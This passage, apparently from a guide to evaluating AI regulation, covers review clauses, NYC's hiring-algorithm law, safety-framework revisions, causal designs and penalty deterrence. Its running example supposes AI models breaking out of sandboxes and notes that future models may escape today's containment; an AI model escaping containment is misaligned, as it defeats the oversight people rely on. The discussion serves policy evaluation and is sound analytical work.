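One such study is under way at the University of New South Wales and will survey young people four times. Its protocol, *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes following the Australian social media minimum age legislation* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026), appeared in a journal in August 2026, eight months after the age limit began. The study is separate from the official one, although one of its authors, Aliza Werner-Seidler, also sits on eSafety's advisory group. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026), a companion paper by most of the same team,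 notes that previous reviews found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health. If the link is that weak, a fall of four or five percentage points in the share of children using social media would barely change average well-being, and a study of a few hundred people would almost certainly miss the change.

### Whether AI laws fix an outcome

Review clauses in AI laws mostly fix dates. Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate parts of the Act every four years from August 2028 and the whole Act every four years from August 2029. The Commission must pay attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, the technical standards in use, and the number of companies entering the market. In the terms used for SB 53, the first three are measures of activity and compliance, and the last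 is a measure of the law's possible cost to business. The Commission must also consider the effect of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes changes, but the article sets no measure, baseline or comparison for that effect.

SB 53 provides for three annual reports from 2027, none of which has to estimate whether the law made incidents rarer. The Office of Emergency Services will summarize incidents, and the attorney general will summarize reports from whistleblowers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

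Legislators have reasonable grounds for leaving outcome measures out of a statute. They would be guessing at measures for a technology that changes every few months, and amending a law is much slower than amending a research plan. The Australian parliament left eSafety's outcome measures out of its age limit law, which it passed about a year before the limit took effect. The regulator used part of that time to write questionnaires and survey families.

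A regulator or a university could do the same for an AI law such as New York's RAISE Act. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 an evaluator can still register a primary outcome and ask developers for their 2026 incident logs. An evaluator who starts after the first reports arrive can still recover those logs, but will already know some of the results when choosing what to count.

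## Checking that the regime was applied

A finding that a rule made no difference means little, even in a well-planned study, until the evaluator knows whether companies followed the rule and whether anyone enforced it. If break-outs continue after the sandbox inspections begin, but engineers inspected only a quarter of the sandboxes, the study has barely tested whether inspections prevent break-outs.

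Partial application also shrinks whatever effect the rule has:

effect of the rule = effect where inspections happen × share of sandboxes inspected

If inspecting a sandbox cuts its break-outs by 40% and engineers inspect 25% of the sandboxes, total break-outs fall by only 10%, assuming all the sandboxes were equally risky to begin with. Detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as much data, so a study designed to detect a 40% reduction would probably miss this one.

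| | Fewer break-outs than expected without the rule | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers did most of the inspections | Inspections probably work | Evidence against the idea, if the study was large enough |
| Engineers did few of the inspections | Something else probably caused the fall | The rule failed as enforced, and the idea is still untested |

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

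New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or ranks job applicants and candidates for promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, lists the duties on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

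The auditor, who must be independent of the employer, calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't ban tools with low ratios. Its supporters expected publicity to discourage the use of biased tools, because applicants could avoid them and employers would fear action under federal discrimination law.

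A group of 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job-board profiles of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), reports that they found audits posted by 18 employers (5%) and notices posted by 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

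We can't conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers using the same software can have different duties, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

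The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. Some are innocent; for example, the employer may use no such tool or may send its notices by email. Others may be breaches, such as when an employer has paid for an audit but keeps it private to avoid lawsuits. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which the researchers call "null compliance". Outsiders can therefore count the employers that show they complied, but can't calculate a rate of non-compliance. One employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City to comply, so the law had changed its conduct without producing an audit.

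The 5% figure is also weak evidence about the city as a whole. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the researchers added employers whose audits they had already found, which probably raised the count.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. If employers mostly publish favorable results, published ratios could improve every year without hiring becoming any fairer.

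### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors concluded that the department had not designed or put in place an effective enforcement system (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff re-examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

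These numbers don't give a violation rate of 17 in 32, because the violations are only potential and one company may account for several. The department also took the 32 companies from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so all had made some attempt to comply. The re-examination still casts serious doubt on the department's reviews, because even if only five of the 17 were real breaches, the department missed at least four of them.

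In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner told the city council that her department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. This is very weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most applicants also have no way of knowing whether a covered tool assessed them.

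Mayuga explained that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for this law. But the auditors found that it had made little use of the help available, including its own enforcement workbook and the city's technology office. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so it is unlikely to find much evidence for or against widespread non-compliance.

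Local Law 144 has therefore barely tested the idea that published bias audits make hiring fairer. More inspectors would solve only part of the problem, because the law lets employers decide whether they are covered. According to the 2024 study, the law also gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. City legislators can reasonably count all of this against the law as written, but it is a poor reason for another legislature to reject bias audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on laws like New York City's but requires notices without audits.

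Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans by the city's new administration to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450 and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Evaluators of Local Law 144 should analyze any period of stricter enforcement separately from the first years, even though employers' duties under the law are the same.

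### Scoring voluntary commitments

Usually no agency checks whether companies keep voluntary commitments, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed a set of eight commitments. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes/no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. For each question, a company scored 1 if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the commitment, and 0 if the researchers didn't find enough evidence. They didn't use leaks or press reports.

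The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. The average there was 17%, or eight positive answers out of a possible 48, and 11 companies scored zero.

These percentages measure only publicly documented compliance, so actual compliance may be higher. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the commitment on weights hardly applies to them. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

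A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either, because a company may have done the same work before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Supporters of the White House accord of September 2026 could ask its signatories for such a report. The 2025 scores would need an update to serve as a baseline for the accord, because they exclude everything companies published after 2024.

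At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. This is easy to check, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not. It is much harder to establish whether the others follow their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the texts of the 12 published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median, but these scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies keep them.

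*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the developers define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, and revise their commitments unilaterally. An evaluator therefore also has to check whether those commitments have changed.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

When developers revise a framework, they usually publish some account of what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how complete these accounts are. Zhu collected all the public versions he could retrieve of the 12 developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and he compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from them, covering 710 commitments, including new ones. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or how strongly it binds the developer. For each material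 change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of it.

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes.

| What the developer's account conveyed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general type, but not the direction or substance of the change | 134 | 34% |
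| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. The 30% figure is more reliable, because when two AI models recoded a small sample, their codes matched Zhu's in 94% of decisions about whether an account mentioned a change at all, but in only 76% when they also had to separate full from partial mentions. Claude models helped with the original coding and ran all the reliability checks, although their maker, Anthropic, is one of the developers studied. Only Zhu has checked the codes by hand.

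The percentages exclude four revisions by xAI, which published no account of them, and five by Anthropic, which published marked-up versions showing every change. Anthropic published no marked-up version of its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and its account of that revision gave no indication of 27 of the 86 material changes. One of those 27 removed a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

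In another case, Google DeepMind had defined a dangerous level of AI-driven research partly by the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

Zhu also reports that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to just under half of all material changes, although a new commitment doesn't necessarily make up for a lost one. Among the revisions that came with an account, 70% of weakenings counted as silent under Zhu's broader definition, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. As Zhu says, this doesn't show that anyone meant to hide the changes.

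SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what changed, so Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. The share of changes that developers left unmentioned was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

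### How a moving standard can make compliance look stable

Suppose a developer's framework contains 20 commitments in 2026, and the developer keeps 18 of them. In 2027 it deletes 10 commitments and stops honoring them, then keeps 9 of the remaining 10. Its compliance rate is 90% in both years, but it keeps half as many commitments in 2027.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments in the current framework | 20 | 10 |
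| Commitments kept | 18 | 9 |
| Compliance with the current framework | 90% | 90% |
| Compliance with the 2026 framework | 90% | 45% |

An auditor who looks only at the current text will report steady compliance, even though the developer does half as much as before. Compliance can also fall when conduct improves. If the developer had kept the same 18 promises, added ten more and kept five of those, its compliance would have fallen from 90% to 77% (23 of 30).

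The evaluator should therefore score each year's conduct against both the original framework and the current one, and publish both results. Some deleted commitments will be obsolete, for example because they concern a model the developer has withdrawn. The evaluator should list these and explain why they no longer count. They must also save a copy of the original text, because developers sometimes alter it without changing the web address or version label. Zhu found nine files replaced in this way, two of them with material alterations.

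### A checklist for the evaluator

Four questions cover most of what an evaluator needs to know about how a regime was applied. The last column gives the answers for Local Law 144 up to June 2025.

| Question | Evidence to collect | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | A list that someone other than the companies can check | Unknown, because employers decide for themselves |
| What did they do? | Records of each required act, and of what companies did before the rule | In late 2023, 18 of 391 employers had a posted audit; the number of unposted audits is unknown |
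| Who verified it? | Independent checks on a random sample, including companies that claim to be exempt | The department reviewed 32 companies, all chosen because they had posted audits, and the Comptroller's staff rechecked them |
| What enforcement followed? | Warnings, penalties, and whether companies then fixed the problem | Few actions, and no follow-up to make sure that employers fixed problems (Timko and Schmidt) |

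The evaluator should answer these questions before seeing the outcome data, and the registered plan should specify how the answers will affect the verdict. For the sandbox inspections, the plan could treat a precise finding of no benefit as evidence against the idea only if engineers completed at least 80% of the required inspections. Below that level, the finding would count only against the rule as enforced.

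The main comparison should include every developer the rule covers, even if many skip their inspections. Looking only at those that complied could make the rule seem more effective than it is, for the same reason that comparing Australian children who lost their accounts with those who kept them could be misleading.

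## Comparing with what would have happened without the regime

Companies can obey a well-enforced law without becoming any safer, so an evaluator who has checked the enforcement still has to estimate what would have happened without the law. For example, if some states adopt an AI safety law and others don't, the evaluator could compare outcomes in the two groups.

| AI incidents | Year before | Year after | Change |
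|---|---|---|---|
| States with the law | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| States without it | 50 | 80 | +30 |

Opponents can say that incidents rose by 20 under the law. Supporters can say that the law prevented ten. Both sums are right, but opponents are assuming that incidents would have stayed at 50 without the law, while supporters are assuming that they would have risen by 30, as they did elsewhere. The supporters' method is called difference-in-differences:

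estimated effect = (70 − 50) − (80 − 50) = −10

Its assumption is easier to believe here, since something was clearly pushing incidents up everywhere. But every design for estimating a counterfactual depends on an assumption the evaluator can't fully check.

| Design | Source of the counterfactual | What has to be true | Sign that it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | The same places before the rule | Nothing else changed the outcome | The outcome was already rising or falling |
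| Difference-in-differences | The change in places without the rule | Both groups would have changed equally | The groups were already drifting apart |
| Synthetic control | A weighted blend of places without the rule | A blend that matched the past would have kept matching | A poor match before the rule, or equally large gaps in places without it |
| Threshold comparison | Cases just outside the rule's scope | Nobody can choose their side of the line | Cases bunch just below the line |
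| Random assignment | Cases that a lottery left out | The lottery produced similar groups that don't affect each other | The groups differed beforehand, or one copied the other |

A before-and-after comparison can be convincing when an outcome has been steady for years and then changes abruptly. The number of AI incidents is seldom steady, and it can also be too small for such a comparison, as in the before-and-after tests on autonomous vehicles.

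Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, incidents would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025) note in *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, an OECD working paper, that nobody can verify this assumption directly, although earlier data can make it more or less plausible. If, over the previous two years, incidents had risen from 45 to 50 in the states with the law and from 20 to 50 in the others, the estimate of −10 would deserve little trust.

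The evaluator should also specify in the registered plan whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in numbers or in percentages. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 130 in the states with the law and from 50 to 70 elsewhere. If both groups would have gained the same number without the law, the states with it would have reached 120, so the law added ten incidents. If both would have grown by the same percentage, those states would have reached 140, so the law prevented ten.

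### When the rule affects the comparison group

A spillover is a regime's effect on places or firms outside its scope. Spillovers can distort the estimate in either direction. All three rows below fit the figures in the first example and have an estimated effect of −10.

| What the law did elsewhere | Incidents in each group without the law | True effect where it applies | True effect elsewhere | Total |
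|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Pushed five incidents there | 75 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Prevented ten there too | 90 | −20 | −10 | −30 |

In the second row, the law only moved incidents across the border, perhaps because attackers switched to developers it doesn't cover. In the third, developers made their models safer for customers everywhere, so the estimate misses two-thirds of the benefit. The evaluator can't distinguish the rows using only the incident counts. Evidence on where attackers went, or on whether developers changed the models they sell elsewhere, might help.

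Sometimes a better comparison group is available. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines whether customers punish a company that discloses a breach, because fear of lost revenue is supposed to be the main way that disclosure laws improve security. It studies the retailer Home Depot, from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. The researchers compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, reasoning that customers of the isolated stores had nowhere else to go. Sales at Lowe's would have been a poor comparison, since customers who left Home Depot would probably have gone there.

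The study found no relative decline at stores with a rival nearby, but this evidence is too weak to support its conclusion that disclosure laws may be ineffective. The margin of error on sales was about 18% either way, so a substantial loss was possible. The figures for store visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But the study covered only one retailer over 11 weeks, and disclosure can also work by prompting customers to protect themselves.

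### One state, a legal threshold or a lottery

When a single state adopts a law, there may be no other state similar enough to compare it with. Synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of several states. Suppose that for several years before the law, the adopting state's incident count closely matched 60% of state A's plus 40% of state B's. The same weighted average after the law estimates how many incidents the adopting state would have had without it. If A goes from 40 incidents to 70 and B from 65 to 95, that average rises from 50 to 80.

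To judge whether a gap between the blend and the real state could be due to chance, the evaluator repeats the comparison for each state without a law. With 20 such states, the adopting state would have the largest of the 21 gaps by chance about 5% of the time. Kesari (2022) used a version of this method to study how California's 2016 data breach notification standards affected medical identity theft.

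A threshold comparison, or regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a legal threshold. Jacobzone and colleagues describe a study of drivers whom police in Washington state had stopped and tested for alcohol. Drivers just over the 0.08 limit were much like those just under it, except that they faced punishment. Those over the limit were less likely to be caught driving drunk again, and the same was true at 0.15, where penalties increase. Drivers can't precisely control their blood alcohol, but an AI developer can easily stop training just short of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. If several do so because of the law, the companies just below the threshold may no longer be comparable to those just above it.

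Random assignment avoids most of these problems. A state that can afford to inspect only 50 of 200 sandboxes has to leave out 150 anyway, so it could choose the 50 by lottery, as some workplace-safety inspectors have done. If it intends to inspect them all, it can randomize the order and use those still waiting as the comparison group. Jacobzone and colleagues recommend both methods where people object to excluding anyone, but the lottery has to happen before the program starts.

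### Breach-disclosure laws as an older model

The closest precedent for AI disclosure rules is probably the US state laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is lost. California's took effect in 2003, and 44 more states had followed by the end of 2009. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect.

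"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimates the effect of state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. Its outcome measure is the number of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission in each half-year from 2002 to 2009. The number of reported breaches was unsuitable because companies report more of them once a law requires it. The paper's fixed-effects model gives every state its own baseline and every period its own national level, so the estimate comes from how complaints changed in a state when its law took effect, compared with other states at the time.

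Romanosky and colleagues estimated in a pre-publication version of their paper that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Their estimate in the published article was 6.1%.

The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner, a pattern that would have made the comparison suspect. One of the California law's sponsors attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". Such haphazard legislation is useful to evaluators because it makes the timing closer to random. The laws might also have encouraged more victims to complain, so the researchers adjusted for newspaper coverage of identity theft, and the result held. Spillovers between states were likely, because a company in Oregon that loses a Californian's data must follow California's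 law, but adjusting for trade between states left the estimate unchanged.

I would still treat the size of the effect as uncertain.

When Romanosky and colleagues measured complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4% and was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%. The outcome also includes identity theft that has nothing to do with company breaches. If breaches cause 30% of all identity theft, which is near the top of the available estimates, a 5.7% fall overall means that breach-related theft fell by 19%. That is a large effect for laws that work partly through warning letters, since 44% of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored theirs.

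Different start dates cause another problem, which few researchers recognized in 2011. Suppose two states would each have had 100 incidents a year without a law, and the law cuts incidents by 10 in its first year and by 30 in its second. State A adopts the law in year 2 and state B in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| State B | 100 | 100 | 90 |

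Between years 1 and 2, incidents in state A fall by 10 while those in state B stay level, which correctly gives an effect of −10 for A's law. Between years 2 and 3, incidents in B fall by 10 as its law begins, but those in A fall by 20 because the effect of its law is still growing. With A as the comparison, B's law seems to have added 10 incidents. A standard fixed-effects model averages the two results and gives an effect of zero, although the law reduced incidents in both states.

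The remedy is to compare each adopting state only with states that have no law yet. The bias may be small for the breach laws, since Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that the effect grew over time. Kesari (2024) re-examined the question with a form of synthetic control designed for laws adopted at different times. According to the abstract that Public Citizen reproduced, basic disclosure duties had small effects, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%, though this may be because extra warning letters led more people to complain.

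Studies disagree about whether breach notification laws reduce the number of breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* finds no decrease between 2003 and 2018, whereas *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* finds a significant one. Both use difference-in-differences, so naming the design in advance isn't enough to settle a dispute. For AI disclosure rules, the most useful lesson is probably Kesari's point that details such as who receives the report can matter more than whether a law exists.

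### State laws on AI content in election campaigns

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (November 2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber of the University of Washington applied the same kind of model to an AI rule. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws on deceptive or harmful AI content in elections; two prohibit it and 24 require a label. The researchers collected material from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025, and used AI detectors to estimate how much of it was AI-generated.

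The detectors flagged 7.6% of text samples and 6.1% of images, and AI use rose over the period. Candidates almost never disclosed it. The researchers found a disclosure on one website and on none of the 505 flagged X images they checked by hand.

To estimate the laws' effect, the study compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, relative to candidates in other states in the same year. It adjusted for party, incumbency, funding and, where possible, the district's political leaning. The analysis excluded about 45% of candidates because they had no usable content, and only 14 states went from having no law to having one during the period.

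| Candidates | Estimated difference in AI content | 95% interval | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 | 7,175 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 | 817 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 | 6,205 |
| Municipal | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 | 144 |

In the abstract, Gueorguieva and colleagues write that candidates in states with these laws do not produce measurably less AI content, but in the introduction they report modestly less in federal races. The abstract is the better summary, but only if "not measurably" means that the data can't show whether the laws made a difference. The researchers call the overall difference "essentially zero", which the interval doesn't support. The scores appear to run from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content), and the average for each type of race in 2024 was between 0.050 and 0.066. The overall result is therefore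 consistent with the laws having eliminated nearly all AI content or having increased it by more than a third.

The interval around the federal estimate excludes zero, but the estimate is fragile. A fall of 0.035 would be large, more than half the average for House candidates. The data include 870 House candidates from 2024 but only 6 from 2023 and 12 from 2025, and all the Senate candidates ran in 2024. Since candidates on the same ballot face the same law, the before-and-after comparison within a state depends on those 18 candidates at most. When the researchers used a second record of which candidates the laws covered, the federal estimate nearly doubled to −0.063, although the two records disagreed on only 0.2% of candidates.

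A simpler comparison in the same study gives the opposite result, with slightly more AI content among candidates subject to the laws. States may have passed the laws because their campaigns already used more AI. The researchers warn that none of these differences shows that the laws changed anyone's behavior.

### What the campaign study could have detected

The outcome measures AI use, but at least 16 of the 26 laws apply explicitly to deceptive content alone, and a campaign can obey a labeling law without using any less AI. If 5% of AI content were deceptive and a law eliminated all of it, the average score would fall from 0.060 to 0.057, a change less than a tenth as large as the study's margin of error. The study also excluded video, where many deepfakes appear. The researchers chose this measure because it could reveal a broader reluctance to use AI, but it can't show whether voters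 saw less deception.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. The researchers tested their image detector on 340 images, half of them made by AI. It missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. It flagged 6.1% of the campaign images, which is lower than the false alarm rate in the test. The detector presumably has a lower false alarm rate on ordinary campaign photos, but we can't tell how many of the flagged images were made by AI.

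If the errors are the same everywhere, they shrink any difference between states:

measured difference = true difference × (share of AI content caught − share of other content wrongly flagged)

With the error rates from the image test, a true fall of ten percentage points would be measured as a fall of about six. The state-law comparison seems to rely mainly on text, though, and the researchers used a different detector for text that has done well in independent tests. It would be worse if campaigns in states with laws disguised their AI text more carefully, because the laws would then seem to reduce AI use when they had only reduced detection.

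The staggered start dates could also bias the result, because the model can use states that already had a law as comparisons for states that adopted one later. None of the robustness checks the researchers describe corrects for this, and the published estimates don't show which way the bias would run.

The November 2026 elections allow a better test. Six states adopted their laws in 2025, so their House candidates ran without a law in 2024 and with one in 2026. An evaluator could compare these candidates with those in states that still have no law. People would judge whether each item in a sample of the content is deceptive and whether it carries a label.

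### Why frontier AI is harder

The campaign laws are easier to study than laws on frontier developers because they apply to thousands of candidates, each in one state, while there are only a few frontier developers and each operates in many states.

| Difficulty | What it undermines | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Any comparison between companies | Random assignment of sandboxes or inspection dates within each company |
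| One model sold everywhere | Comparisons between users in different states | Comparisons between models or developers |
| Overlapping laws | Crediting a change to one law | Random assignment of one extra duty |
| Compliance before the start date | Baselines from just before the law | Difference-in-differences or synthetic control with an earlier baseline |
| Fast-changing capabilities | Before-and-after comparisons | Random assignment, or difference-in-differences between similar models in the same months |

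Suppose a state has six frontier developers and randomly chooses three for inspections. There are only 20 ways to choose them, so even the strongest possible result, in which the inspected companies have the three lowest incident counts, would occur 5% of the time if inspections had no effect. Randomly assigning inspections among 200 separate sandboxes gives a far stronger test, provided that engineers don't apply what they learn from an inspected sandbox to the others. If they do, the inspections will seem less effective than they are.

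When a developer sells the same model in California and Texas, a comparison of users in the two states will show no effect, however well California's law works. The comparison has to be between models the law covers and models it doesn't. These differ in size, and so probably in danger, which makes the assumption of parallel trends hard to defend. Comparing models just above and just below the law's size threshold would deal with the difference in size, but it requires many models close to the threshold.

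This comparison becomes harder in January 2027, when New York's law takes effect and covers many of the same companies as California's. An evaluator can estimate the combined effect of the laws or the effect of adding one more duty. Random assignment suits the second estimate because both groups remain subject to all the other laws.

Early compliance hides part of a law's benefit if the baseline comes from the period when companies were preparing for it. Suppose incidents fall from 60 to 50 during preparation, then to 45 once the law takes effect. A baseline from the preparation year shows a fall of 5 instead of 15. The evaluator should use data from before legislators introduced the bill, though a longer gap leaves more time for other things to change. Early compliance also looks like a failure of the parallel-trends assumption, because in both cases the regulated and unregulated groups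 diverge before the law takes effect. Dated company records could show whether engineers made the changes to prepare for the law.

AI models improve too quickly for most before-and-after comparisons to work, since next year's models may be able to escape from sandboxes that contain today's models. Random assignment avoids this problem because both groups face the new models at the same time, but the result may not apply to the next generation of models.

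No design in the table is likely to give a firm estimate of how SB 53 as a whole has affected the safety of frontier models. A state could get a much better estimate for a new duty, such as outside inspections, if it randomized the start dates. None of these methods can measure the effect on catastrophes, which are too rare to compare.

### Simulated effects

Because real comparisons are difficult, some researchers simulate policies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) began with 31 possible actions against political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public, then scored how severe and widespread the harm seemed in each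 version.

Barnett and colleagues state that their method measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction. The counterfactual is a story that a language model wrote, so a high score means that a policy sounds helpful. They propose using the method to choose policies for proper evaluation later.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of consumers. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the companies and the regulator. Keeping parts of the benchmarks secret brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but moved them further apart on a few. This is a useful warning against expecting secret tests to solve gaming, and researchers could check it against real benchmarks.

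The same simulation would be a poor test of a rule that makes developers spend more on safety. In the model, safety spending lowers the probability of incidents because the researchers programmed it to, so any simulated benefit would mostly reflect that assumption. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor. An evaluator who wanted to test one of its hypotheses would have to register the prediction and compare it with what real companies do.

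Simulation is more reliable for testing the evaluator's own method. For example, before collecting campaign data, researchers could generate artificial data in which a law eliminates every deceptive image, then run their planned analysis on it. If the analysis usually finds no effect, they need a different outcome measure or many more candidates.

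## Testing claims of deterrence

A law works by deterrence when fear of its penalties helps make companies safer. Even a good comparison group can show only that companies became safer under the law, not why. Managers may have feared a penalty, but they may also have taken an inspector's advice or learned from a competitor's accident.

### When a breach pays

The usual starting point is a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, who treated breaking the law as a choice like any other, with costs and benefits. In its simplest form, his model predicts that a penalty deters a breach if:

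gain from the breach < probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

If a developer would save $5 million by skipping a safety test that its own framework promises, a $1 million fine can't deter the developer, even if the fine is certain. A $100 million fine can, if the developer thinks the chance of paying it is above 5%.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the amount depends on severity, and a large frontier developer can be penalized for four things: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. Letting a model escape is not itself one of these violations, and a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less in its framework.

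The maximum penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law's main duties begin. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets a higher maximum for developers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The table applies both maximums to the skipped test, treating a euro as a dollar and assuming that skipping the test counts as one violation under either law.

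| | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, any large developer | $1 million | Impossible |
| EU, company with $500 million in revenue | $15 million | 33% |
| EU, company with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | 0.8% |

These comparisons are rough, because fines for several violations could add up to more under SB 53 and regulators rarely impose the maximum. The vetoed SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives SB 1047's limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the limits would have been $100 million and then $300 million.

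### Costs beyond the fine

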